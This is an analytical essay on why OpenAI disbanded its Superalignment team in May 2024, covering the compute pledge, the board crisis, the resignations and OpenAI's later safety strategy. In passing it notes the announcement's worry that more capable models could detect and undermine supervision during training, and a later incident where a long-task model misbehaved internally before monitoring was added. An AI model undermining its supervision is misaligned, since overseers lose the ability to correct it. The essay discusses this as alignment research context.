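# The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024 and what it says about the team's research approach

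## The Superalignment team: its aim, its plan and its end

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced its Superalignment research team in July 2023 and gave it four years to work out how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, a little over ten months later, after both of its leaders had resigned on the same day. The team had a definite research plan, and people might conclude from the team's closure that the plan was no good.

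Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A very capable system can be badly aligned if it is good at reaching a goal other than the one people had in mind. Superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety described as doing well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, as people do. Compute is the processing capacity, mostly on specialized chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. A company's research teams have to share it, so an allotment of compute works much like a budget.

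### What OpenAI announced in July 2023

In 2023 a standard way to align a chatbot was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People read pairs of answers from the model and mark the one they prefer. Engineers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. Then they train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The method depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, because otherwise training pushes the chatbot toward answers that look good.

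OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on July 5, 2023, centered on the problem of supervising AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, wrote that current alignment techniques rely on human supervision, which will not be reliable for such systems, so the techniques "will not scale to superintelligence". They thought such systems could arrive within the decade. A careful reader can usually check a summary of a news story against the story, but a subtle security hole in a very long computer program is harder to catch. If a system is much smarter than its judges, they could have trouble judging almost anything it produces.

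They added two more worries in a footnote. Developers rely on models that behave well in training also behaving well in use, and on models being unable to notice and undermine supervision during training. Either assumption could fail in a more capable system. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, praised this framing of the problem but would have changed the footnote's "could" to "will".

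OpenAI's answer was to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that does alignment research about as well as a human expert. The company would then use large amounts of compute to scale up that system's work and, step by step, align more capable systems. On a podcast that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike described the plan as training a roughly human-level alignment researcher that can work automatically, then asking it to figure out how to align superintelligence. The team's job was to make the first automated researcher and have good grounds to trust it; its members did not expect to solve the final problem themselves. The announcement divided that job into three tasks.

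1. **A scalable training method.** The team needed a way to train models on work that people find hard to evaluate. One route was scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. A model might, for example, point out suspicious lines in a long program, so that a human reviewer can look at those lines first. The other route was to study generalization, that is, how a model that people supervise on tasks they can check goes on to behave on tasks they can't.
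2. **Validation.** Having trained a model, the team had to find out whether it was in fact aligned. OpenAI wanted to automate the search for bad behavior, and also the search for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings, which researchers call automated interpretability.
3. **Stress tests.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its own methods caught the worst of them. An airport tests its baggage screeners in a similar way when it sends a fake weapon through the machine.

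From here on, "the approach" means the plan to build and check a human-level automated alignment researcher, then use it to align stronger systems. Leike had led OpenAI's previous alignment group, and most of that group joined the new team. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), the earlier group's work rested on training AI systems with human feedback, training them to assist human evaluation, and training them to do alignment research. OpenAI was therefore already pursuing much of the approach before the Superalignment team existed, so the history of the approach is separate from that of the team.

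The new team had a deadline, a co-leader with great standing in the company, and a public promise of resources. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to the problem over four years. It did not promise 20% of any compute it acquired later. Even so, Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", AIwire reported. The company also wanted to hire machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, because it saw superintelligence alignment as fundamentally a machine learning problem.

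OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" on superintelligence alignment and expected many other teams to contribute. It kept the work separate from its efforts to make current products such as ChatGPT safer. It also warned that the team's priorities would probably change a lot as it learned more, so a later change of direction would, by itself, have been consistent with the plan.

The announcement set a goal of solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, which Leike took to mean by mid-2027. It mentioned "increasingly useful metrics for progress" but gave no intermediate milestones. In May 2024, with less than a quarter of the time gone, outsiders had no published schedule for judging the team's progress.

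Another footnote in the announcement set out what would count as success. OpenAI would count the problem as solved only if it could also persuade other machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that its solution worked. By this standard, people outside the company would largely judge whether the research had succeeded. If the team could not reach very high confidence in its solutions, OpenAI hoped that the findings would still help the company and everyone else plan accordingly.

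### How the team ended in May 2024

On May 14, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a message to staff from Sam Altman, the chief executive, announcing that Sutskever was leaving. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the development of GPT-4, would replace him as chief scientist. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but both men were polite about the departure. Altman wrote that Sutskever had something "personally meaningful" to work on, and Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

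Leike left within hours. *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024) reported in Fortune the next morning that his whole statement that Tuesday was "I resigned."

Later accounts disagree on the date of Leike's resignation post. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* dates it to May 15. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article of May 21 that is otherwise the most detailed early report on the team's troubles, dates it to Friday, May 17. That can't be right, because Hetzner's article quoted the post two days earlier. CBS News' *OpenAI leader Jan Leike resigns* also places the resignation earlier in the week and only the explanation on Friday. The order matters a little because news of the team's closure came out that Friday, and a reader who thinks Leike resigned the same day could take the resignation for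 a protest against the closure.

On Friday, May 17, Leike explained the resignation in a series of posts on X. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes short of compute, which made the research increasingly hard. Most newspapers quoted Leike's statement that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) also quotes the end of the thread, where Leike urged OpenAI's employees to act with the gravity their work called for and said that they could bring about the cultural change the company needed.

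Leike said this just after quitting, and it gives only his side of a long quarrel. It is still useful evidence, because he had designed the plan with Sutskever and run the team throughout, so he would have been among the first to know if the experiments had discredited the approach. In the passages the press quoted, he complained about priorities, compute and culture, and called the work itself "crucial research". His resignation therefore can't be read as an admission that the approach had failed, though his statements don't settle much about it either, because a departing leader has an obvious motive to blame the employer and spare the research.

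The closure became public the same day. OpenAI told Bloomberg News that it would no longer keep the team as a standalone unit and was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024). A fuller version of the same Bloomberg story, Daily Maverick's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), adds that John Schulman, another cofounder, would become scientific lead for the company's alignment work. By late August, Fortune (2024) was listing Schulman among the safety researchers who had left.

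On May 18, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in a joint post. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), they said that making a new technology safe for the first time isn't easy and that OpenAI was willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

It is less clear when the team stopped existing. Kahn writes that after the two resignations, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. But OpenAI told Axios that the integration had begun "weeks ago", which would put its start before either leader resigned. Both accounts could be true if the company had been moving people for some time and formally ended the team only when its leaders left. If OpenAI's version is right, the resignations can't fully explain the closure. The company also had a reason to prefer that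 version, since a reorganization already under way looks better than a team falling apart.

### Four things that "abandoned" can mean

People who say that OpenAI abandoned Superalignment may mean any of four events. These events often happen together, but each can happen without the others, and different people decide them.

In May 2024 OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, an organizational change that the company preferred to call integration. Axios noted that Google and Meta had also broken up or scattered safety teams, and that all these companies argued that safety work goes better when people do it throughout the company than in a silo. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the best way to get safety work resources and a say in company decisions. These arguments are about how to manage safety work, not about which research methods work.

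A company and the press can disagree about whether a team has been closed even when they agree about who now does its work. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, but nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk.

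A company can also **withdraw resources** from a team without closing it. By Kahn's account, Superalignment never received anything close to the compute that OpenAI had promised, and Tech Brew, summarizing a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%. If those reports are right, OpenAI did not deliver most of the promised compute, so "withdraw" is not quite accurate. Conversely, a company can close a team and give its former members more resources in their new positions.

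OpenAI would have **dropped the approach** only if nobody there still pursued that line of research under any name. The team's closure doesn't establish this, because 25 people moved to other teams could continue the same work. OpenAI certainly went on doing alignment research of some kind. Its job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that looks for scalable methods to make models follow instructions and report honestly on what they did. That is weak evidence about the 2023 plan, since a company can study honesty in models without meaning to build an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI had not solved the problem some other way either. In September 2026, it acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully automates its own improvement and is also aligned (Fortune, 2026).

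In the widest sense, a whole field drops an approach. Researchers at many companies, universities and institutes would have to stop working on it, each for their own reasons, and no single chief executive can make that happen. An outsider could learn much more about the approach from this than from one firm's decision. The field had not dropped the Superalignment team's approach by 2026, when Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, published experiments with what it calls automated alignment researchers.

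### The inference

Soon after the closure, The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* raised the possibility that people at OpenAI had overestimated the risk from very advanced AI, that management noticed and cut resources, and that the safety researchers felt misunderstood and left. The article quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, who wrote that people who gather around a belief in an impending "Great Evil" grow more extreme, become toxic to the organization that funds them, and eventually leave. The Decoder contrasted this theory with the views of Schulman, whom OpenAI had just put in charge of alignment. Schulman thought AGI was possible within two or three years and was open to slowing down training and deployment if it came early, so he would have been an odd choice for a company that had decided the danger was imaginary.

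LeCun's charge was that the team had the wrong idea of the danger. That is a separate matter from whether its method was any good. One could think superintelligence is far off and still admire the plan for aligning it, or fear it greatly and think the plan hopeless. But the step from the team's fate to the team's error is the same in both cases, and for the method it runs like this:

1. OpenAI abandoned the approach.
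2. The people who abandoned it were able to judge its merit.
3. They would have kept it if it had been promising.
4. So the approach was not promising.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. But premise 3 is hard to believe without premise 2, because people who can't tell a promising approach from a hopeless one aren't especially likely to keep the promising ones. "Abandoned" also has to mean the same thing throughout. If it means closing a team, premise 1 is clearly true, but premise 3 then means that OpenAI would not have closed a team whose approach was promising, which depends on how the company was run in the spring of 2024. If it means dropping the line of research, premise 3 is easier to accept, but premise 1 needs evidence that the events of May 2024 don't supply.

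## Why the team ended: computing power, the board crisis and departures

The usual account attributes the team's end to a shortage of computing power and to office politics. OpenAI promised the team a large amount of compute and delivered a small part of it. In November 2023 Sutskever helped to fire Altman, the firing failed, and the team lost the only leader who could get it more compute. The shortage grew worse, Leike resigned, and OpenAI closed the team, which no longer had a leader. If that is right, the closure had little to do with whether the team's approach was good. But the evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others. For instance, Sutskever has testified under oath about his part in the firing, while the claim that his loss of influence worsened the shortage rests on anonymous sources who didn't all agree.

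### What OpenAI promised

In its announcement, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. That leaves open what counts as secured, when the compute would arrive and who would get it.

Leike cleared up the first point within weeks, telling AXRP that the figure covered all the computing power OpenAI had access to in July 2023 plus what it had already ordered. He repeated this definition to Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The pledge therefore included chips that had not yet arrived, which made it larger than a fifth of the machines then running.

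Leike told AXRP that OpenAI wanted a number large enough to show that it was serious, but that a much larger one than 20% could have raised doubts about whether the company could realistically keep the promise and still train its most advanced models. He thought the commitment was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and possibly larger than all the others combined.

Compute mattered more to this team than it would to most safety teams, because its approach depended on turning compute into alignment research. Leike gave some examples of how the team could use it. A model that criticizes another model's work can write many critiques and keep the best, which takes more compute but gives human judges better help. Researchers can run an automated interpretability method on an entire large network instead of a small part of it. And if the automated alignment researcher ever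 worked, the team would want to run it as much as the hardware allowed. The team had the staff for this plan, but without enough chips it could carry out only part of it.

Nobody seems to have settled when the team would get its 20%. In Kahn's Fortune article, the main source on the shortage, one person said there were never clear metrics for calculating the figure. The team didn't know whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

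### The pledge in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, including those on order, could do 100 units of computing a year. A fifth of that is 20 units, or 5 a year if the team receives it in equal parts over four years. Suppose also that the company's total use grows as new chips arrive, from 40 units in the first year, when many of the orders are still outstanding, to 100, 250 and 600 in the next three years.

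The table gives the team's share of everything OpenAI uses in each year. All the figures are illustrative.

| Year | Company's total use | Team gets 5 units every year | Team gets 20 units every year | Team gets 1 unit a year, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 units | 12.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 100 units | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 250 units | 2% | 8% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 600 units | 0.8% | 3.3% | 2.8% |

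With 5 units a year, the team's share falls from 12.5% to under 1%, even though OpenAI keeps its promise and doesn't cut the team's budget. The share falls because the promised amount is fixed while OpenAI's total computing power grows. Similarly, someone who promises a charity a fifth of this year's salary, spread over four years, will hardly notice the payments after a few large raises.

Under the reading with 20 units every year, the team would get four times as much compute. This reading is possible because a chip can still be used after a year's work, so "20% of the compute" could mean a fifth of the machines for the whole period. But in this example, the team would get half of all the compute OpenAI used in the first year, and it is hard to believe that the company meant that.

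Many people understood the pledge to be even larger. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. A fifth of all the computing power the company used over the four years would be 198 units, almost ten times the 20 units under the narrowest reading. One of Wiblin's listeners asked whether the pledge might end up small compared with the company's growing spending on more capable models. Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and that the pledge was a lot more than a threefold increase on that.

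There was a research reason to leave much of the compute until late, even though putting most of it in the fourth year looks like a trick. Leike told Wiblin that none of the existing methods was really ready to run at scale. On AXRP he said that the team had roughly two years to work out the research problems, after which most of the remaining work should be engineering. The automated researcher would come last and use the most compute. A company that believed in the plan could therefore have sensibly held back much of the compute at first, but it would still have had to tell the team so and keep the team until the fourth year.

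### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. Instead, the team received a share of the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. That share was far below 20% of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Between budget meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, or extra chip capacity for new projects, but the sources said senior leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas, although the team did publish a paper on its experiments in December 2023.

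Fortune's reporting is fairly strong evidence that the team got much less computing power than it expected. All the sources agreed on this, and Leike had complained of the same shortage under his own name four days earlier. The sources also described a procedure and identified executives, which makes the story easier to refute if it is false. OpenAI could have settled the question by publishing how much computing power the team received. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

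However, the sources may not have been independent. People on a small team who face the same shortage will talk about it, so agreement among six of them is weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers. Some had presumably also just seen their team dissolved and had reason to be angry.

The 1% to 2% of compute that the New Yorker reported was also on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. Older chips do less work in the same time, so the real share may have been smaller than the percentage suggests. If the figure is right, it shows that the team was not getting 5% a year. It doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise, because a team on the late schedule would also get 1% or 2% in the early years. The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI closed the team in the first, so nobody can know what the team would have received in the fourth.

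The reports also leave out how other teams fared. Chips were scarce at OpenAI, and managers may have turned down flex requests from all over the company. If they refused most teams, the refusals show mainly that the Superalignment team had no special protection, which is still surprising given the public promise behind it. If they approved most other teams' requests, the Superalignment team was refused unusually often, and that would need explaining. Kahn reports the refusals but not the executives' reasons. In 2023 Leike told AXRP he was "pretty optimistic" that the team could get more compute if it found a good way to use it. Either the executives didn't think the proposals were good enough, or good proposals weren't enough to get the compute. The sources' accounts fit both explanations.

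### Why the sources were anonymous

Fortune's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) or both. At OpenAI, that equity could be worth a great deal. Kahn reports that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement with a strict non-disparagement clause. The company could take back their vested equity if they criticized it in public or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Employees had heard that they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

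After the news site Vox reported these terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting its exit paperwork. Even if all of this is true, the clause could have kept people quiet, because employees couldn't know that OpenAI would never use it.

The agreements gave the sources a good reason to hide their names even if everything they said was accurate, so their anonymity is less suspicious than it would otherwise be. For the same reason, the silence of other former employees in the spring of 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. The clause deterred only criticism, so an employee could have said without risk that the team had received plenty of compute.

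Senator Grassley's office wrote a letter about the restrictions, citing an open letter in which OpenAI employees asked AI companies to exempt staff from such agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public about risks. By August 2024, according to NDTV (2024), OpenAI had pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, except where the agreement was mutual.

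### OpenAI's later account of the pledge

OpenAI eventually addressed the 20% commitment, though not to Fortune, after five US senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman in the summer of 2024. In the letter, which Schatz's office published, they asked what steps OpenAI would take to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources to research on AI safety", and what percentage it was dedicating if it did not mean to reach 20%. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would uphold its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, NDTV reported. On August 1 Altman added in a post on X that the commitment was to safety efforts "across the entire company".

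The 2023 record supports part of this. OpenAI had pledged the compute to a problem that it expected many teams to work on. Leike said much the same at the time, though he had every reason to claim the compute for his own team. He told Wiblin that it was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team", and that another team that was better at large-scale work might end up using much of it. A small allocation for the Superalignment team therefore didn't by itself break the pledge. Press reports that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute to the team itself overstated the announcement.

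But Kwon and Altman also widened the purpose of the compute commitment from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. OpenAI had treated the two as separate in 2023. If compute for ChatGPT's safeguards counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target with work it would have done anyway to sell its products. The senators had made this easier by asking about "AI safety" and leaving out the words "secured to date". In the answer and post as NDTV reported them, neither Kwon nor Altman gave a figure for how much compute had gone to superintelligence alignment by then, in the Superalignment team or elsewhere.

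OpenAI's 20% pledge is easy to confuse with a more recent figure. In August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the company's estimate of the extra computing power its new monitoring uses. That estimate is not evidence of how much computing power the Superalignment team received in 2023 and 2024, though under Altman's wide reading of the pledge, OpenAI could perhaps count the monitoring toward it.

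### The board crisis

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI could fire the company's chief executive. In November 2023 Sutskever, a member of that board, voted to remove Altman as chief executive, and the board chose him to deliver the news. OpenAI's staff rebelled. Within days Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part in the removal, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board.

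Sutskever officially kept his job for about six more months. Some reports said he led the Superalignment team remotely during that time, but Kahn's sources said he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. If they are right, the team had both of its leaders for only about four and a half of its ten months, and Leike ran it alone for the rest.

The same sources said that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. This is plausible, because he was a cofounder and the chief scientist, and until November he helped to oversee the chief executive. Leike had led alignment research at the company since 2021 but had no comparable position. When a company divides a scarce resource every quarter, each team's share depends partly on who argues for it. A team whose results may be years away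 has little else to support its request, whereas a team that works on ChatGPT can point to its customers.

### What the 2026 trial added

In 2024, much of what outsiders knew about the crisis came from leaks and short public statements. In spring 2026, several of the people involved testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk cofounded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival, xAI. He accused the defendants of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves.

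Sutskever testified on May 11. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he confirmed that he had thought about acting to remove Altman for at least a year before the vote. At the board's request, he had put together a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said Altman's conduct didn't help achieve any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI.

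A year before the vote was November 2022, more than seven months before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, so the quarrel can't have begun over the team's results or its compute. When OpenAI made its pledge in July 2023, one of the two men who signed the announcement was already considering whether to remove the chief executive, whose goodwill the pledge would depend on.

Other witnesses gave similar reasons for the firing. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that there was no single cause and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press). Tasha McCauley, who had also voted to fire Altman, spoke of resistance to oversight, lies and complaints from senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). All three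 witnesses had been on the losing side in 2023. Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty, but KTVU's live coverage, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, quotes him as conceding "a breakdown of trust between me and the board" and reports that he also acknowledged a big difference of opinion. Both sides therefore agreed that the fight was about trust, and nobody in the reported testimony traced it to a dispute over how to align superintelligence.

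Sutskever also said he signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien report. Changing sides would not necessarily have restored his standing with the people he had voted against. McCauley testified that she and other board members heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them of "an evil coup". This is hearsay from someone on the losing side, but it suggests how hard it might have been for Sutskever to return and ask for more chips.

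Murati's role doesn't fit the simple explanation that Altman's allies denied Sutskever's team computing power as revenge for the vote. Fortune's sources said she was among the executives involved in refusing the team's requests. But Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", Reuters reported, so she is unlikely to have punished him for turning on Altman. Scarce chips and pressure from other teams would explain her part in the refusals at least as well.

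The trial added little information about the Superalignment team itself. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, mentioned the team and said that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. According to The Mendocino Voice, she learned at the end of 2024 that the team would be disbanded, but OpenAI had closed it more than six months earlier. She or the reporter probably confused two events, so her account is weak evidence of why this team closed. Board member Jeremy Kolter testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. But he joined the board in August 2024, three months after the team closed.

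On May 18 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, after deliberating for less than two hours. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal. The court didn't decide whether Altman had lied to the board, and the Superalignment team's budget was not at issue. Neither the verdict nor the testimony against Altman shows whether OpenAI treated the team well.

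### Did the crisis cause the shortage?

Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute grew worse after the fight between Altman and the board. One disagreed and said the team had struggled to get compute from the start, before Sutskever took part in firing Altman.

These accounts partly agree. Nobody in Kahn's article said that the team ever had the compute OpenAI had promised, and a shortage that began in the first month could have worsened by the sixth. The sources disagree about how much difference the board crisis made. The five-to-one majority doesn't settle this, because the sixth source may have had a better view of the early budgets.

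If the sixth source is right, the team was already short of compute while Sutskever, its co-leader, was chief scientist, sat on the board and was in good standing. In that case, his influence had not helped the team much, and losing it can't be the main cause of the shortage. More likely, OpenAI announced the 20% figure without ever budgeting for it. The lack of any agreed way to calculate the 20% fits this explanation well.

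Of the two accounts, the sixth source's gives less reason to judge the team's approach by its closure. If the team was short of compute from the start, bad results can't have been the reason, because it had no results yet. Executives might have doubted the plan from the beginning, but then it is odd that they let the company publicly promise so much for it.

The majority's version leaves a little more room for the possibility that a judgment on the research played a part. The crisis came in November 2023, and the team published its paper in December. If access to compute did get worse that winter, the timing fits both Sutskever's fall and executives being unimpressed by the first results. Growing demand for chips in the rest of the company could also be a cause. Fortune's sources blamed Sutskever's absence, and they were well placed to see its effects, but they were on the team's side and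 may have been reluctant to say that executives found its work disappointing. Without a record of what McGrew, Murati and the others said when they refused the requests, the claim that the crisis made the shortage worse is probably true but unproven.

### From the resignations to the closure

By his own account, Leike resigned partly because of the shortage of computing power and partly because of a longer-running disagreement over the company's priorities. Sutskever, however, had already stopped working at OpenAI half a year before his formal employment ended in May 2024.

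Kahn wrote that at least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in recent months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. That criticism is about OpenAI's leaders and doesn't imply any view of the team's research. In August, Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that the departures had continued over the summer.

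The leaders' resignations explain the timing of OpenAI's decision to close the team better than they explain the decision itself. Although the order of events suggests that the team closed because its leaders left, OpenAI could have replaced them. It was putting Schulman in charge of alignment research anyway, so it could have given him the team and kept the name, the deadline and the staff together.

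OpenAI explained the team's end as an organizational change to integrate the researchers into its other work, and did not cite any failure of the research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, thought integrating the researchers might have merit but that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

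## Whether OpenAI's leaders were also rejecting the method

The compute shortage and the board crisis could explain the closure even if nobody at OpenAI ever judged the team's research. But executives decided every quarter how many chips the research was worth, and they repeatedly gave it few. The team could have lost its fights over compute partly because the company's leaders preferred a different way of making AI safe, which they described publicly the day after the closure became news.

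### What Altman and Brockman answered

Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike, which a developers' forum reprinted as *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, is mostly about OpenAI's strategy. They gave GPT-4 as an example, saying that OpenAI's teams put a lot of effort into making the model safe to release, then kept improving its behavior and the monitoring for abuse as they learned from its use. They added that OpenAI needs "a very tight feedback loop", rigorous testing, strong security and "harmony of safety and capabilities" because nobody can imagine every future scenario.

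In a tight feedback loop, little time passes between a failure and its correction. For example, OpenAI releases a model, people use it in ways the company didn't expect, and staff see what goes wrong and fix it. The Superalignment plan couldn't provide such quick feedback on its most important question, because nobody can test whether an automated researcher can align a system smarter than people until both exist. Executives who trust quick feedback would be reluctant to fund such a plan.

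Altman and Brockman didn't reject the plan. They named scalable oversight, one of the two training routes in the 2023 announcement, among the hard problems OpenAI had to solve to deliver more capable systems safely. They also promised safety research "targeting different timescales", but didn't mention the automated alignment researcher. None of this is strong evidence, because two executives answering a damaging resignation would want to sound committed to every kind of safety work, and they would be unlikely to put a technical critique in a short public post.

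About ten days after the closure, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, made up of Altman and three other directors. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's processes and safeguards, and it did no alignment research. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) is therefore misleading when it describes the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one. At most, the committee replaced the attention that the board had once paid to safety decisions.

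### Learning from deployment

OpenAI explained its preference at greater length in *How we think about safety and alignment*, published by early March 2025. The company used to think of AGI as a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing ones. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems.

The kind of safety research that makes sense depends on which of these pictures is right. If AGI comes in a jump, people can learn little about it from today's systems and can only rehearse for it. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases systems in steps, studies how people use and misuse them, and applies the lessons to the next. OpenAI wrote that it takes incremental steps "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states", which reads almost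 like a criticism of Superalignment. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI had started from such an end state, superintelligence, and asked what people would need to control it.

In the same statement, however, OpenAI wrote that it believed people could harness increased intelligence to align superintelligence, though nobody had proven this yet. That is the central idea of the approach. OpenAI also said it was looking for alignment methods that get better as models get more capable, working on scalable oversight, and exploring ways to improve alignment directly by using compute. Since OpenAI listed so much of the approach as current research, it probably had not concluded that the approach couldn't work.

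The 2023 plan was also more incremental than the contrast suggests. The team meant to align a roughly human-level system first, then stronger ones step by step. When OpenAI founded the team in July 2023, it had already released ChatGPT and favored learning from deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and the company had decided, as generative AI advanced, that the safest approach was to get the technology into many people's hands and expose its flaws quickly. For at least a few months, then, OpenAI's leaders either saw no conflict between this strategy and Superalignment or were willing to accept one.

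There is a real underlying disagreement about how far lessons from one system apply to the next. OpenAI conceded that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. The Superalignment team existed because those insights might not apply at all once people can no longer check a model's work, since learning from deployment depends on somebody noticing the failures.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI that both sides could cite. During limited internal use, a model that the company had trained for long tasks failed in ways that its existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. The company reasonably concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". But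 the method worked because staff could recognize the bad behavior and stop it in time, and the Superalignment team was preparing for systems whose bad behavior people might be unable to recognize or stop.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticized the 2025 statement for another reason. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of rewriting its own safety history and thought the statement tilted the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint is about who has to prove what before a release, so it would be just as serious if the Superalignment team's research had no chance of succeeding.

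### The case that the closure was also a verdict

Those who see the closure as a verdict on the research can point to the refusal of the team's requests for compute. Compute is among an AI company's scarcest resources, and leaders allocate it each quarter according to what they expect to get from each use. When they refuse a team's request, they are judging that the chips will do more good elsewhere. Saying that the team failed for lack of compute therefore doesn't rule out doubt about its work, since such doubt would lead leaders to refuse its requests. Those who refused them included the vice president of research and the chief technology officer, who presumably knew more about the team's unpublished work than any outsider did.

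A supporter of integration could also argue that safety researchers who sit next to the people training the next model see it early, learn which problems actually come up, and can get a fix into the product. RLHF is a good example. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, names Leike as one of RLHF's inventors and notes that people credit it with making language models useful for chat. A supporter could say that an alignment method used in ordinary chatbots has done more for safety than any plan for machines that don't exist yet. Several AI safety experts also told Holmes, the reporter for The Information, that separating Superalignment from other teams might have been a problem all along, partly because it can create an us-versus-them dynamic.

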